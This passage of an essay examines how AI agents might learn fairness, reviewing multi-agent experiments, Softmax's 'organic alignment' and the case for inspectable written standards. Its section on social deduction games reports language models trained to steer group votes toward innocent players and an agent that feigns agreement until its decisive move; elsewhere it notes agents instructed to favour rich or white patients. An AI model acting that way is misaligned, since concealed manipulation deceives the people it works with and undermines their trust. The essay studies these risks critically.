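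In Peschl and colleagues' main experiment, an agent had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles in a grid world that also contained breakable vases. One simulated demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The agent also had a hand-written reward for deliveries. Peschl and colleagues tried different ratios of priorities among the three tasks, with 25 comparisons each, and in most cases the agent's behaviour closely matched the ratio they wanted. However, the comparisons came from a formula, and the match became much worse when a tenth of the answers were random. They also did not test the method on dividing gains.

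In another test, they trained an agent only on the two demonstrators' rewards and always preferred the attempt that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators had avoided breaking vases and the weights could not be negative. This protection disappears if any of the rewards ignores vases. When the delivery reward was included, agents broke more vases if deliveries had more weight.

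The same property would preserve an unfair standard that all the demonstrators shared. If every demonstrator came from the population where green players get 2 out of 10, no choice of weights would produce an even split. When demonstrators disagree, the outcome depends on the one person who makes the comparisons. She can give a demonstrator's view almost no weight, and the method includes no check on whether she should. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that technical methods alone cannot determine which values an agent should have.

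### Debates over hospital beds

Developers could have agents debate the trade-off instead of leaving it to one person. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had language models debate how to divide beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. One agent could consult philosophical texts on an assigned theory of ethics. Its opponent was either an ordinary agent or one instructed to favour patients who were, for example, white, young, male or rich. In each of 600 debates, both agents proposed allocations over three rounds.

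Chaki and colleagues scored each patient by the share of needed resources that the patient received in any amount. Someone who needs nursing and a ventilator scores 0.5 with one hour of nursing and no ventilator, so a token amount of a resource counts as much as the full amount. The table shows the lowest score among the eight patients, averaged over debates, for five of the six theories. Rawlsian ethics aims directly at raising the lowest score. Prioritarian ethics gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and care ethics stresses dependency and relationships.

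| Ethical agent's theory | Ethical agent facing ordinary agent | Ordinary agent | Ethical agent facing biased agent | Biased agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can lead to a joint allocation that is fairer than either agent would have reached alone. These scores don't establish that, because they are for each agent's final proposal, not a joint decision. We would also need the biased agent's scores when it works alone to tell whether debate made it fairer.

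Whatever theory they followed, the ethical agents made proposals that were worse for the worst-off patient when their opponent was biased. There is some evidence that they influenced the biased agent too, since its average ranged from 0.061 to 0.503 depending on its opponent's theory. But that average was lowest against the Rawlsian agent, which should have argued hardest for the worst-off patient. The Rawlsian agent's own minimum was also worse than the prioritarian agent's.

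Chaki and colleagues describe in full a debate between a utilitarian agent and an ordinary one, in which discussion made the outcome worse. The worst-off patient's score fell from 0.50 in the utilitarian agent's first proposal to 0.25 by the end. The agents quickly agreed about beds and ventilators, but then kept promising more of one medicine without taking it from anyone. Their final proposals handed out 50 and 53 units, although the hospital had only 45.

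Chaki and colleagues attribute the limits of debate to Arrow's theorem. Under this theorem, no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. But the theorem doesn't prevent two agents from agreeing on a fair allocation in a particular case or agreeing to ignore a patient's race. The biased agent's instructions are a simpler explanation for its low scores.

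### What language models agree on

Language models may agree easily when none of them has an advantage to protect. In an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, groups of five students had to agree unanimously on a rule for distributing income before they knew which income each of them would get. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language-model agents in place of the students, and varied the models and the language of the agents' role descriptions. The table shows how many groups chose each rule.

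| | Highest minimum income | Highest average | Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | Highest average with limited inequality | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| AI agents, main experiment | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| English descriptions | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin descriptions | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
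| Spanish descriptions | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

In the main experiment, the AI groups agreed more often than the students, and individual agents moved closer to their group's choice. However, the outcome depended heavily on the model and language. Groups of Chinese models chose the maximin rule, which makes the lowest income as high as possible, 14 times out of 33, compared with 4 for US models. When the descriptions were in Spanish, almost half of the groups failed to agree. A developer who changes the model behind a group of agents may therefore also change the group's standard of fairness, even if the instructions stay the same.

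Deck and colleagues' agents also chose before they knew their incomes, and their payoffs were only symbolic. By contrast, a blue player who gets 8 of 10 units would give up some of them by agreeing to a fairer rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether discussion could overturn an unfair norm that benefits some of the agents.

*Learning to Be Fair* (2026) proposes a simulation that comes closer to such conflicts. Its language-model agents have different roles, relationships and moral commitments. They negotiate over resources in two scenarios, give each other verbal feedback and reflect on it, so researchers can follow how the agents' ideas of fairness change. Besides standard measures of allocation, the simulation takes into account procedure and how satisfied the agents are. Satisfaction needs careful interpretation, though, because a green player who has never got more than 2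 units from a blue one might be satisfied with 3.

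## The argument for learning fairness among equals

Groups of agents can settle on unfair norms, but the people who write rules for AI systems or rate their answers can also get fairness wrong. Softmax, an AI company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, regards control by fixed rules as a trap. It wants AI systems to learn how to treat others by living among them, an approach it calls organic alignment.

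Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines alignment as sharing fundamental goals. In what it calls organic alignment, individuals who depend on each other adopt their group's flourishing as a common goal. Its main analogy is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different work but both serve the organism. Softmax trains agents by multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds. It hopes that they will first learn to align in small groups, and that each group will then act as a larger agent and learn to align with other groups, until the agents can align with humans.

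Bloomin and Shear returned to the subject in October 2026 with the essay "Origins of Trust". According to its summary in Softmax's *Essays and research*, every alignment plan ends with AI systems we trust, and there are two theories of where that trust comes from.

Organic alignment isn't a theory of fairness, because a group can flourish at the expense of some of its members. A body can flourish while individual cells die for it. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, a 2025 interview on the Complex Systems podcast, Shear mentions that damaged cells kill themselves rather than become cancerous. A group of agents could also flourish while one member did all the unpleasant work. The argument needs five premises to reach a conclusion about fairness, and Softmax asserts only some of them.

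| | Premise | Does Softmax assert it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People become fair chiefly through dealings among equals | In part: it says that people align within groups, but not that the members must be equals |
| 2 | Mutual dependence and the power to refuse do the work | In part: it asserts dependence, but the power to refuse unfair terms is an addition |
| 3 | Training can give artificial agents the same conditions | Yes, as a research aim |
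| 4 | Fairness learned among agents extends to humans | In part: it expects alignment to extend to humans, but does not mention fairness |
| 5 | Standards imposed from above fail as systems grow more capable | Yes |

### Premise 1: people become fair among equals

Piaget held a version of this premise. *Trust and Cooperation* offers some independent support by arguing that ethics is an evolved body of cultural knowledge that encourages people to act for the good of their society, and that trust and cooperation are central to how ethics works.

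But adults can pass on what a culture knows. A parent can tell a child that taking turns works, so she doesn't have to discover it by quarrelling. In the experiments on children, a sentence of advice from an adult changed how much they shared, and the example of unfair peers made them less generous. Shear himself often cites unequal relationships, such as the bond between parents and children, and in the Complex Systems interview he describes raising an AI as partly a parenting problem.

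A defender of the argument could concede that children don't learn fairness chiefly from other children. Adults may teach the rule, while other children give a child a reason to follow it when no adult is watching, since a playmate who gets too little can stop playing. This would fit the finding that children endorse equal sharing years before they practise it. However, this weaker premise supports only the weaker conclusion that AI systems need social experience as well as instruction.

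### Premise 2: dependence and refusal do the work

In Shear's view, people and cells mostly behave well because they care about the whole they belong to, while police and immune systems catch the exceptions. He also wants AI that can refuse harmful requests, according to a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*. In the Complex Systems interview, he adds that humans, unlike dogs, ask themselves whether they belong to the right group and can choose to leave. Refusing an unfair share is different from refusing a harmful request or leaving a group, so the argument for learning fairness among equals has to add it.

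Dependence and the ability to refuse aren't enough to produce fairness. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depend on each other and can retaliate, yet naive learners end up defecting against each other. A green player who is offered 2 of 10 units by a blue player can refuse, but then she gets nothing, so the unfair norm survives.

If she could get 4 units from another partner, the blue player would have to offer her at least 4 to keep her. If he could also get 4 elsewhere, neither would accept less than that, and they would have only 2 units left to bargain over. This repairs the premise by defining equals as agents with equally good alternatives. The agents would still need a way to learn to use those alternatives, such as Advantage Alignment.

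### Premise 3: training can supply the same conditions

*Alignment first, intelligence later*, a post by a researcher Softmax has funded, reports that agents in the company's simulations tend to find stable roles. The post gives no measurements, and stable roles can be unfair. In one experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, two agents did nearly all the cleaning while others ate the apples.

This argument is difficult to apply to artificial agents because they don't grow up. A child who cheats a friend has to face her again the next day, but a developer can copy an agent, reset it or run it under a new name. Shear points out in the Complex Systems interview that an instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, handles at most 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and then starts again with no memory. An agent that forgets its partners can't punish them for past conduct, and one that gets a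 new name loses its bad reputation.

*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader objection. It argues that trust rests on the way a group notices deviations and pushes back without anyone deciding to. Nobody writes this mechanism down, and the essay concludes that training cannot instil it in an AI.

Experiments with learning agents partly answer both objections. An agent can forget each game and still keep what it learned, because training changes the numbers that determine its behaviour. Piche and colleagues' agents learned to reciprocate from many separate ten-round games. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned from one another's sanctions which acts their group disapproved of. Training can therefore instil norms that nobody has written down, at least in simple worlds.

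Shear also wants agents to keep learning after their release, because families and countries keep changing, but he says that nobody knows how to make this work indefinitely. One danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out what a model learned before. Another is mode collapse, in which the model settles on one kind of answer whatever the situation. Either could destroy a sense of fairness the agent had already acquired, so this part of the premise depends on engineering that doesn't exist yet.

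### Training on social deduction games

Social training can also teach agents to manipulate others. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games with secret roles. In Werewolf, a few players are wolves, and the group discusses who they are and votes to remove suspects. In Avalon, a good team tries to complete missions while hidden members of an evil team work against it.

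Rewarding a model only for winning worked poorly. On a scale where 1 means winning every game, the average reward in Werewolf peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Avalon it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A player can win because of other players' mistakes or lose despite arguing well, so it is hard to tell from the result which remarks helped.

More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for working out which team each Avalon player belonged to, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 percent. They then trained a whole side together, rewarding both reading and influencing other players. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side's win rate rose from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent. Against nine other models playing the wolves, the trained side won between 72 and 96 percent of games.

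In another experiment, the model played the Minion, who knows which player is the Werewolf and wins if the Werewolf does. Training rewarded the model for getting the others to vote for an innocent player of its choice. With a DeepSeek model, Zhang and colleagues report gains of 28.7 percent in votes for the chosen target and 48 percent in the Werewolf team's win rate. A small Qwen model gained the least, at 2.1 and 4.1 percent.

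In the game Avalon, the Assassin is on the evil team and can still win at the end by identifying Merlin, a good player. An agent trained in this role only on whether its side won often gave short replies agreeing with the others during the missions and saved its effort for the final guess. An agent that did this in a real group would look cooperative until its decisive move.

The results are preliminary. One of the published training curves is a placeholder for an unfinished run. Blinded raters also preferred the trained models' play, but it is unclear from the description whether a language model supplied some of the ratings.

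Zhang and colleagues recognise that influence can serve good or bad ends. They recommend assessing whether an agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves an appropriate goal. An agent could learn to conform if it is rewarded only for agreeing, or to deceive if it is rewarded only for persuading others.

Supporters of social learning could reply that these games reward deception by design and that developers can choose better ones. Better games would help, but ordinary bargaining also rewards some concealment. A seller who would accept $50 can gain by claiming that she needs $80. Any training that includes bargaining over private information will therefore need some other way to encourage honesty.

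### Premise 4: fairness among agents extends to humans

Shear thinks care begins locally and spreads outwards, from a family to a neighbourhood to a city. In the Complex Systems interview, he says AIs could come to see themselves as part of humanity in this way if people treat them as members. If people treat AIs as mere tools, he expects the AIs to conclude that they don't belong.

Cooperation within a group doesn't always spread beyond it. According to *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, communities of trust can become insular and distrust outsiders. Some of the mechanisms that make them valuable also cause these problems, so people can reduce the problems but not eliminate them. In the Softmax essay *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) acknowledges that human societies have produced slavery and factory farming. Farm animals depend on people but have no power to refuse, and human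 cooperation has done little to protect them.

Humans could lose their power to refuse if AI systems no longer needed them. Suppose a person and an AI agent can produce 10 units together, the person can produce 1 alone, and they follow a norm of splitting the gain from working together equally.

| Agent produces alone | Gain from working together | Person gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
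| 5 | 4 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The norm stays the same in all three rows, but the person's share falls as the agent becomes more capable. Once the agent can produce more than 9 units alone, working together brings no gain and the norm gives it no reason to share anything.

Shear answers that an agent that cares about a group won't abandon it just because it can. In the Complex Systems interview, he says he would not press a button that made him an all-powerful god if this were incompatible with loving his family. He also expects there to be a great many AIs, so others would remain if one went wrong.

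This answer holds only if agents that came to care about others by depending on them still care when the dependence ends. Hughes and colleagues' agents shared with others that could give nothing back, but the designers had given them a dislike of having more than others. Piche and colleagues' agents, which had no such preference, took on average more than half from partners that never retaliated. A direct test would train agents to share with each other while they need each other, and then let them divide something with people who cannot refuse.

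### Premise 5: standards from above fail

Softmax argues that control works well until the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI grows smarter. Rules would therefore work best for weak systems, which need them least. In the Complex Systems interview, Shear adds that a system that simply does what its user wants would also help a terrorist make nerve gas, and that fixed rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee.

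Moral standards also change. Agarwal notes that a hundred years ago, many people thought it obvious that good parents beat their children. An AI system that stuck to the standards of its first release could become equally outdated.

Agarwal also discusses an online poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Red is always safe for the person who presses it, but the number of deaths depends on the whole group. If 10 people out of 100 press blue, 10 die. If 49 do, 49 die, but if 51 do, nobody dies. The best choice for the group therefore depends on what its members are likely to do, which they could learn by playing repeatedly. Language models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned at length more often chose red. Agarwal warns, however, that small changes in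 wording can change their answers.

These examples show that rules can be wrong or incomplete, but not that groups do better. A system intelligent enough to find the flaws in a bad rule may also find flaws in its group's norms. Stating a norm can help considerably, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in NormGym, and developers can revise written rules when standards change.

Social training still has someone in charge, who chooses the games, sets the payoffs and decides who can refuse. These choices shape what agents come to regard as fair, just as rules do, but they are harder for an outsider to recognise as a standard.

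The best reply is that developers can't revise a rule until they discover it is wrong, and the people it harms are often the first to know. A system that interacts with those people and notices their objections could find the fault sooner. This is a good reason for AI systems to learn from the people they affect, but developers could still keep written rules.

### The case for standards people can inspect

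People can examine written principles and examples before a developer releases a system. Suppose a restaurant uses an AI system to divide tips. If the system follows a written rule to divide them by hours worked, the staff can read the rule, object that it ignores skill, and check each week's payments against it. If the system learned from a thousand example divisions, the staff can count how often the cooks got less than the waiters. If it learned from millions of games with other agents, the staff have no comparable document to examine and must rely mainly on testing what the system does.

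Inspection reduces how much people have to take on trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that trust always involves a risk that others will let us down, and that we wouldn't need it if their conduct were guaranteed. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2023) distinguishes trust between individuals from the social trust that lets strangers rely on each other. He expects people to confuse the two and think of AIs as friends when they are services, and he warns that the corporations that control AIs will take advantage of the mistake. If he is right, the restaurant's staff need a standard they can hold the system's owner to, because they shouldn't rely on the system caring about them.

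But a model doesn't always learn what its examples seem to teach. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o selfish examples, yet it chose even splits in the ultimatum game. Systems that learn from examples therefore need testing, just like those that learn socially.

A written standard still gives testers an advantage, because it defines what counts as a failure. By contrast, *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* concludes that no standard exists for checking whether an AI has absorbed a group's way of maintaining its norms. If that is correct, nobody could verify before release that social training had worked.

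### Starting with examples and continuing in interaction

Developers can combine the two methods. Agarwal proposes adding a stage called reinforcement learning from social evolution to the usual training on text and ratings. Language models learned some programming by reading code, but improved greatly once they trained on problems with answers that a computer could check. Agarwal expects bargaining, reputation and the repair of trust to require similar practice, in environments where other agents respond.

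Piche and colleagues' experiments already had this form, and in them naive learning wiped out the cooperative tendencies that the models had started with.

The first stage has to teach what a model learns poorly from live play, especially how to treat people who can't refuse. Its examples should also show how a fair person responds to a defection and when she forgives it, and they should preserve disagreements about what is fair. The second stage has to teach the model to resist exploiters without losing what it learned in the first.

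One way to protect earlier learning is to penalise the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, as developers often do when they train language models on ratings:

training reward = payoff − c × departure from the first-stage model

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. In the standard version, the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its possible actions have moved. Once training has balanced the two terms, the odds of choosing one action over another are the first-stage odds multiplied by e^(difference in payoff / c).

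Suppose that after the first stage, a model dividing 10 units in a dictator game gives away half 95 percent of the time and keeps everything the other 5 percent. Keeping everything earns it 5 more units. If the second stage includes such games, they will affect how much the model ends up sharing.

| c | Gives half (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 92 |
| 5 | 87 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 1 | 11 |

A strong penalty preserves the sharing, but if the first stage taught the model to forgive endlessly, the penalty also makes retaliation harder to learn. Developers could instead reward equal shares directly in games where the other party can't refuse, and let the model learn from its partners' responses in other games.

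Developers would also need tests separate from the training reward. In their team experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the win rate out of the main reward and used it to check whether the new skills mattered in complete games. A written standard of fairness could be used for the same kind of check. Agarwal suggests several properties of a good norm that developers could also test: others can predict what an agent following it will do, weaker agents can learn it, small changes in conditions don't lead to disaster, and it doesn't require exceptional virtue from everyone.

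If the model keeps learning after its release, as Shear wants, developers would have to repeat these tests for as long as it is in use, because tests done before release cover only the model as it was then.
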